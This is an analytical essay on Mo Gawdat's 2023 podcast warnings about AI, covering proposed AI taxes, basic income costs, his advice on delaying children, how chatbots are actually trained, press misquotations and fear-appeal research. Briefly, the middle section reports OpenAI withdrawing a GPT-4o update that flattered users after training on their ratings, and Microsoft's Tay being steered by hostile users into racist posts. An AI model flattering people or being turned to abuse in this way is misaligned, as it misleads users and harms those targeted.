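|---|---|---|
| 98% of profit | Pays 19.6, keeps 0.4 | Pays nothing, loses 30 |
| 98% of sales | Pays 98, has 2 left to cover costs of 80 | Pays 98, has 2 left to cover costs of 130 |
| 70% of profit | Pays 14, keeps 6 | Pays nothing, loses 30 |
| 70% of sales | Pays 70, has 30 left to cover costs of 80 | Pays 70, has 30 left to cover costs of 130 |

The 98% sales tax would close the first company unless it could raise its price from 100 to 4,000, so that the remaining 2% just covered its costs. The profit tax would let it keep selling but would remove the financial reason to invest in anything new. If an investor has an even chance of making 100 or losing 10, a 98% tax on the winnings turns an expected gain of 45 into an expected loss of 4.

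A 98% tax on profits would also collect nothing from the companies Gawdat most wanted to slow. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026).

Gawdat's two aims for the tax also conflict. He told Fortune that it would force a temporary halt, and that governments and companies could agree on rules in the months it took businesses to find a way around it. The tax makes some sense as a way to force a pause, but a halted industry would have little income to tax, so the tax couldn't also support the people who have lost their jobs.

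Bartlett made the more practical objection that he would go and build his AI in Dubai. "You're right," Gawdat said. "Did I ever say we have an answer to this?" He then raised another problem, that companies would relabel their AI products as "advanced technological progress". He admitted that none of these ideas was definitely going to solve the problem.

He replied to Bartlett that countries without the tax would run out of money, because the gains would go to businesses while the state supported the unemployed. This argument has some merit. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a worst case in which worker displacement cuts tax revenue in developed countries by 15%. But a country that imposes the tax is no better off if its AI companies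 leave, because its employers can still buy the AI from Dubai.

### Later proposals for taxes and income

By 2026 American politicians were proposing their own AI taxes, at rates very different from Gawdat's. In August three House Democrats led by Greg Casar introduced a bill that would charge large AI companies the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens, the small units of text in which they sell AI, or 3% of their AI revenue. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains that these rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as it rises above that. A company would start by paying about 3% of its sales, whether or not it made a profit.

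Rep. Greg Casar said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that taxing the higher of two measures would stop companies from gaming the system by redefining a token, but that wouldn't settle whether a product counts as AI. A company that runs a model anyone can download would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), and companies will presumably say they had some other purpose.

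The Dubai problem is easier to deal with if the tax applies where the customer is. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favour taxing AI services that people buy for their own use and sparing AI that businesses use to produce other things. A British customer's purchase would then be taxable in Britain wherever the seller has its office. Other economists, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Thomson Reuters, think a separate AI tax would do "far less than its supporters hope" and would rather change how governments tax capital in general.

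Senator Bernie Sanders's plan is the closest in spirit to Gawdat's. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans a share in them. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described a public fund that would pay dividends and put money into housing and other needs. The government could take shares even in companies that have no profits, but the fund would still need a source of money for the dividends.

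Those dividends resemble a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Gawdat said such an income would be needed "much closer than people think", but he gave no amount. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. Casar's opening rate of 3% would raise that only if AI sales reached about $108 trillion, more than three times the American economy. A basic income on that scale would need either far higher taxes or the vast growth that Gawdat expects from AI.

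Casar's bill would instead spend its revenue on creating jobs in areas such as house-building and child care. In an essay that Irwin and Brown quote, Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, similarly argues that full employment should come before cash payments, partly because workers with several job offers can demand better conditions. Both positions conflict with Gawdat's assumption that the jobs would be gone and the state's task would be to pay people.

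### Advice to investors, developers and workers

Gawdat told investors to put their money into ethical AI. Bartlett said they would do so only if it paid better, and Gawdat insisted it did. He cited the "toothbrush test" he had learned at Google, which holds that a company will make a lot of money if it solves a real problem so well that a billion people want to use its product twice a day. But the test measures usefulness, or possibly just habit, rather than ethics. Instagram passes it easily, though Gawdat had complained earlier that people were "slaves to the Instagram recommendation engine".

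Gawdat said developers should "write ethical code or leave", since a skilled one would always find other work. He gave Bartlett the opposite advice, saying that if people like him stayed out, "the game loses morals". The same argument applies inside an AI company, where someone who resigns stops contributing to a bad project but also gives up any chance of changing it. Gawdat didn't say how to choose between leaving and staying.

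Gawdat wanted citizens to protest and workers in threatened industries to learn to use AI. He told Fortune that people should use AI only in ways they "wouldn't mind being used against" them, probably his most usable rule. On the podcast he also told people to refuse any AI that merely makes someone richer, though he conceded that they would need to master AI to compete.

### "Maybe wait a couple of years"

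Gawdat made the remark about children near the end, while urging listeners to enjoy their lives. "If you don't have kids, maybe wait a couple of years," he said, so that there would be "a bit of certainty". People who already had children should "go kiss them, go live". When Bartlett asked whether he would seriously consider not having children, Gawdat repeated, "Wait a couple of years."

Bartlett asked if this was because of AI. "It's bigger than artificial intelligence," Gawdat replied, and called the combination of economic trouble, geopolitics, climate change and AI a "perfect storm". He asked whether parents who loved their children would want to expose them to that. He later softened his suggestion to delay having children to making "an informed decision".

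Even so, the advice to delay having children does not follow from his forecasts. He expected "very unfamiliar territory" until the end of the 2040s and thought 2037 would be pivotal. Someone who waited until June 2025 would have been two years older and, on Gawdat's timetable, no closer to certainty. Waiting also reduces some people's chance of having children at all, which he didn't mention.

### Being good parents to AI

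As in *Scary Smart*, Gawdat's main hope was that people would be good parents to AI. On the podcast he said that machines build their "ethics and value system" from the way people chat with them. He said a good example from about 1% of people would be enough, but did not give the calculation behind that figure. Machines raised this way, he said, would "very quickly disobey the bad parent".

However, chatting with a model does not normally change the numbers in its network. Its behaviour comes mainly from training that its developers control. They choose the text it learns from, and they usually ask people to compare pairs of answers. A second model learns from those comparisons to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers.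 Developers also write down how they want a model to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in what it calls a constitution. They can use another AI to grade answers against such a document.

User conversations influence later models when a company selects them for training. OpenAI has let ChatGPT users opt out of this since 2023. Ratings can also influence models, though not always as Gawdat hoped. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered people too much. The company said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded answers people liked to hear, had probably contributed.

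The figure of 1% looks doubtful because, if training gave every conversation equal weight, the kindest 1% of users would supply only 1% of what the system learned from. They could count for more if developers picked out their conversations, but then the developers would be doing the parenting. A small group can influence a system that learns directly from its users, but that group may not be a kind one. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after a small group of hostile users got it to post racist messages.

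A broader version of Gawdat's idea is more plausible. Models learn from human writing, so how people treat one another in public does influence them, though developers filter that writing first. He compared AI to the infant Superman, who became a hero because the Kents raised him to protect people. The companies that train the models are by far the closest match to the Kents, so his advice to developers matters more to the values of AI than his advice to be polite to ChatGPT.

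### Urgency and calm

Bartlett said that telling people to enjoy a cup of coffee "kind of stands in opposition" to calling the situation urgent. Gawdat asked why it had to be one or the other. He admitted that his advice might sound "really weird", but said Sufism, a mystical tradition in Islam, had taught him to commit fully to a task without depending on the result. He said he would keep shouting about AI, and would still try to live well if nobody listened.

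That is a reasonable way for a campaigner to stay sane, and people with demanding causes often do something similar. But it fits less well with his suggestion, moments earlier, that people put off having children until the future was clearer, because he was now telling listeners not to miss out on life by "being caught up in the future".

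## Audience, headlines and reactions, 2023 to 2026

Gawdat wanted listeners to worry enough to act while still enjoying everyday pleasures like coffee. Headlines about the interview mostly conveyed the worry.

### The size of the audience

Bartlett's show has a very large audience, but it is unclear how many of them watched this episode. The available figures are for the whole show and date from after the episode's release. According to Sozai's *Diary Of A CEO Founder Rejected A $100M Deal*, a transcript of a video profile of Bartlett's company, the podcast had 50 million monthly listeners at the end of 2024. Cliffipedia's *The Diary of a CEO*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists 11.3 million YouTube subscribers and 850 million views for the channel in July 2025.

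*The 15 Best Diary of a CEO Episodes* (2026), a ranking by the fan site Diary of CEO Online, includes episodes with 3.9 million to 18.4 million views. Eight of the 15 are numbered between 209 and 237, so they came out not long before Gawdat's, number 252. His episode is not on the list, but the site says it also weighs engagement and lasting impact, so his may have had more viewers than some that are. View counts also don't show how many people watched past the opening minutes or changed their minds.

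### From regulation to children

On the day of release, Fortune led with regulation. Its headline quoted the phrase "beyond an emergency", and the article covered job losses, the 98% tax, machine consciousness and the difficulty of getting rival countries to regulate together. It didn't mention Gawdat's advice about children or that he had at first rejected the word "emergency". It did quote him saying that he was not afraid of the machines and that the biggest threat to humanity was humanity, which is a fair summary of the interview.

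Within a week, his remark about children had become a separate news story. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs software that collects news about AI and sorts it into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. On 6 June, the software classified the remark as a hazard under the title *AI Expert Mo Gawdat Warns Against Having Children Due to AI Risks*, and listed children among the people affected and death among the types of harm.

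The machine-written summary also changed what Gawdat had said. According to the summary, AI is so dangerous that people should delay having children until it is better controlled. Gawdat had suggested waiting a couple of years, and he had told Bartlett that his reasons went beyond AI. An expert's opinion about a plausible future harm was enough for the "hazard" label, so the label is not evidence that he was right. The OECD tells readers not to treat these entries as its official view.

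The line was still circulating in July, when a podcast about couples with two incomes and no children used "Hold Off From Having Kids" in an episode title. According to Metacast's *AI Expert Warns* (2023), the hosts discussed Gawdat's remarks and whether AI should be able to suffer.

Some people who take the risk of extinction very seriously came to a different view about children. Gawdat had asked whether loving parents would want to expose a child to what was coming. In *Would you have a baby in 2024*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that was not about the episode, one commenter was expecting a second child in January. A month after the first was born, the commenter had suddenly felt that "if the world ended tomorrow, it would have been worth it". The commenter argued that much of the value of having a child comes early, so even a short future might be enough, though this reasoning applies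 more clearly to the parent than to the child.

Headlines had left out the qualifications in Gawdat's interviews before. The Jamaica Gleaner's report a week earlier, which had "scum" in its headline, also says that he questioned people who demonise AI and quotes him as saying, "It is humanity which is the threat."

### The Euronews quotation

Palmer's Euronews article *Hold off from having kids* reported on 20 June that Gawdat had told Bartlett the risks were "so bad" that anyone without children should "hold off from having kids". Euronews presents the sentence as a quotation, but it does not appear in the transcript of The Diary of a CEO. In the transcript, Gawdat says "maybe wait a couple of years" and later speaks of "an informed decision", whereas the Euronews version is an instruction with no "maybe" and no end date.

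The quoted sentence also doesn't sound like him. It includes "if you are yet to become a parent", which is how a reporter writes, while Palmer's quotation of the "perfect storm" passage follows the transcript closely. Most likely, a journalist summarized his remarks and a later article put the summary in quotation marks. The OECD entry from two weeks earlier has similar wording (risks "so severe that" people should delay having children), so both may come from an article published in the first days of June.

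This isn't proof, because the transcript contains errors and seems to omit a trailer at the start of the video. However, producers usually make trailers from clips of the conversation itself, and if they did so here, the sentence would appear again later. Only the recording can settle this, and the quotation is best left unused until someone checks it.

Palmer also wrote that Gawdat compared the future to films like *Blade Runner*. In the transcript, Gawdat mentions RoboCop and Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but to say "that's not what I fear at all". Palmer presented the advice about children as the latest of several such warnings from the industry, citing the open letter and the extinction statement, neither of which mentions having children. Palmer did mention that Gawdat now worked for Bartlett's company, which Fortune's article did not.

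Harris (2023) criticised the coverage in *Opportunity or threat?*, published on 15 June by CORQ, a site that covers social media and marketing. Harris objected that the headlines had missed that Gawdat "crucially" told people not to panic. That was correct, but the article also quotes Gawdat telling Bartlett that he is "100% optimistic" about AI and that a machine will be the smartest being on Earth by 2029. Neither remark is in the transcript. The article therefore misrepresents what he said, as did the coverage it criticises, and makes him sound far more cheerful than he was, since he expected trouble until the end of the 2040s.

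### The argument over "emergency"

Gawdat was partly responsible for this himself. On air he criticised both "dystopian evangelists" who say the world is about to end and utopian ones who promise that AI will cure cancer, and complained that very few people were asking what to do. Yet when Bartlett asked how to make people look beyond their immediate needs, Gawdat answered, "To give them the certainty of we're all screwed." Moments later he called the situation "beyond an emergency". Bartlett then imagined a listener in a bedroom with "existential panic", and Gawdat said he had not wanted to cause panic.

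Gawdat drew two lessons from COVID that seem to conflict. At the start he said panic would repeat the pandemic's mistakes, but later he said the whole world should have stayed at home for two weeks when the first patient fell ill. The two are compatible if acting hard and early prevents panic later, which is probably what he meant by "urgency".

Bartlett defended the word "emergency" by saying that people put off anything that isn't in front of them. He said that in polls he had run for a new book, most people accepted $1,000 in return for releasing as much carbon as all private jets emit in a year, provided nobody would know. He took this to mean that people did not yet see climate change as an emergency. It could equally show that they knew the harm and preferred the money, in which case a stronger word would not change their choice.

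His advice to "stage a crisis" has a history in business writing. In a 1995 *Harvard Business Review* article on why companies fail to change, John Kotter described a chief executive who engineered the largest accounting loss in the firm's history to shake people up. But a chief executive can tell frightened employees what to do next and pay them to do it, while Bartlett had no such power over his listeners, let alone over OpenAI.

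The specialists who debated AI alarm that month mostly argued about the extinction statement, not Gawdat. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had signed it. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published on the day the episode came out, Schneier (2023) wrote that he did not think AI would drive people extinct and that he should learn not to sign group statements. He cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that grumpy and annoying machines would come first, then belligerent ones, long before any truly malevolent one. Schneier therefore expected to see new security risks coming well in advance. But he worried about AI and robots that act directly on the physical world, where one flaw can expose every machine of the same type.

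Whether "emergency" was the right word depends a lot on this point. If Brooks is right, people get a series of smaller warnings and can respond to each one. Gawdat believed in a point of no return, after which regulating AI would be like regulating "an angry teenager", and he thought the next tenfold jump might be months away. On that view, waiting for clearer warnings could be fatal. Events since 2023 fit Brooks better, because GPT-5 took more than two years to arrive and companies have so far been able to respond to the misbehaviour of AI agents. A point of no return is still possible, and people might recognise it only after passing it.

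Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind ChatGPT, objected instead that debates about AI causing human extinction were an absurd use of "the public's mind space" and a distraction from real problems (Mollman, 2023). He, too, was criticizing the wider debate, not this episode. Gawdat would have agreed with part of this objection, since he had put the chance of machines wiping people out at about zero.

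The video's YouTube title seems to have lost the label "EMERGENCY EPISODE" at some point. The show's podcast listing began with those words on 1 June 2023, and so did the YouTube title. A later copy of that title, in Summify's *Ex-Google Officer Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, has neither the label nor the inaccurate word "finally". Bartlett's team probably changed the title, though Summify may have shortened it, and the date of any change is unknown. The show still used similar labels, as the same Summify page lists an interview about a war with Iran under the words "URGENT UPDATE".

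### What research says about frightening people

Psychologists have studied for decades whether fear makes people act. In an experiment published in 1965, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others, and urged them to get vaccinated. Of the students who were also given a campus map with the health centre marked and asked to plan a time, 28% went for the injection, compared with 3% of those who got only a booklet. The more frightening booklets changed students' stated intentions but had little effect on whether they went.

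Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On measures of attitudes, intentions or behaviour, the frightened group scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison group (*d* = 0.29), so the average frightened person scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, and the researchers found no sign that fear backfired.

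Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had been less encouraging in *Threatening Communication* (2013). They included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, and that measured actual behaviour. In those experiments, a bigger threat changed behaviour only if people felt able to do something about it. The two reviews disagree about whether fear without a remedy has a small effect or none, but both found that a remedy helps.

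A listener who followed most of Gawdat's remedies, such as marching or being kind to a chatbot, would barely change the risk, whereas a student who gets vaccinated is protected whatever anyone else does. Gawdat told listeners near the end that he didn't know how to fix the big picture. The one remedy that might help them personally was learning to use AI, which they could start the same evening. This evidence suggests that the episode would have led more people to try ChatGPT than to protest, but the research is mostly about health, and the episode's actual effect could have been different.

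Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

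That is good evidence against Gomez's claim where the public's worries are concerned, but weaker evidence about politicians, who have limited time and may drop one bill to work on another. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also very different from following months of news coverage or listening to a persuasive guest for two hours.

### The return interviews

Gawdat's next appearance, around May 2024, was surprisingly calm. He was promoting a book about stress, and "The Impact Of AI" took up about 17 minutes of the interview, which lasted more than two and three-quarter hours, according to VoiceRank's chapter list. His next two interviews were about AI again and had much more alarming titles.

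| Interview | Words in the title | Main forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | "Emergency episode" | A redefined world in 2025 or 2026; mass job losses in one to seven years |
| August 2025 | "The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!" | 15 years of dystopia, then abundance |
| June 2026 | "You Only Have 3 Years Left Before This Hits!" | AGI already here; 30% of jobs gone by 2027 |

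In August 2025, Gawdat still forecast a bad period followed by a good one, as he had in 2023. Fifteen years from then is 2040, which roughly matches his earlier view that machines would make things better in the 2040s. The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025) also records that he was writing a new book, *Alive*, which Bartlett described as something of a follow-on to *Scary Smart*.

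The idea of putting machines in charge, a closing remark in 2023, had become a main theme. According to Video Highlight's summary, *Ex-Google Exec (WARNING): The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell*, Gawdat thought AI would make a better leader than today's politicians because it would not wreck ecosystems or stir up conflict. He expected the dystopia because people would still be giving the machines orders. He had no convincing solution, since the leaders he wanted to replace would have to agree to hand over power.

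Gawdat had also hardened his view of AI's effect on work. In 2023 he told listeners that a person using AI would take their job. By 2025 he was calling the idea that AI would create jobs "100% crap", and *AI is gutting workforces* (Burleigh, 2025) reported that he expected AI to replace "incompetent CEOs" too. His example was Emma, his own AI start-up for relationships, where he said three people were doing what would once have taken 350 developers. That is about 117 developers' work per person, compared with the ten people's work he had imagined in 2023. But Gawdat might never have started a company that needed 350 developers, so the comparison doesn't show that 347 people lost their jobs.

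Bartlett's title included the prospect of heaven after hell, but LADbible's headline, *Former Google executive issues bleak warning for next ’15 years of dystopia’* (2025), omitted heaven. The 2023 headlines had similarly omitted the plea not to panic.

The next interview came out on 1 June 2026, three years to the day after the "Emergency Episode". Its title called Gawdat a "tech whistleblower", though another version has "Ex-Google Officer". The second is accurate. A whistleblower exposes wrongdoing from the inside, but Gawdat had left Google eight years earlier and was taking pre-orders for *Alive*. The "3 years" in the title doesn't fit his forecast either. According to Bartlett's (2026) summary of the conversation in *Tech Whistleblower*, severe job losses could begin as early as 2027, for manual as well as office workers.

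Gawdat and Bartlett also discussed how commercial incentives work against ethical AI. In 2023 Gawdat had insisted that ethical AI was the more profitable investment, so he had moved closer to Bartlett's original objection.

According to the episode notes of The Diary Of A CEO, AGI is already here. The OECD's software classified the interview as another hazard, but the OECD's *Ex-Google X Executive Warns of Imminent Global Disruption from AI* (2026) states that AGI "could arrive by 2027". In 2023, Gawdat used "AGI" to mean machines too intelligent for anyone to regulate, so if AGI had arrived by June 2026, he must have been using a lower standard by then.

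The forecast that 30% of jobs will be gone by 2027 is the most precise Gawdat has made. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so 30% would be about 48 million. The COVID shutdowns of March and April 2020 removed about 22 million, and many of those came back within months. For the forecast to come true, more than twice as many jobs would have to disappear by the end of 2027, which is the more generous reading of "by 2027".

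In September 2026 Gawdat made a vaguer prediction with the same deadline. The Greek journalist Βλαχάκης (2026), in *Mo Gawdat*, reported that he expected the world to be unrecognisable by the end of 2027. Gawdat predicted an "agentic explosion" within a year, driven by agents that can work on long tasks by themselves, and thought it was a mistake to wait for AGI. This forecast has a firmer basis than those he made in 2023, because such agents already exist and can do days of a programmer's work. But in 2023 he had expected the world to be redefined in 2025 or 2026, so his new deadline is at least a year later.
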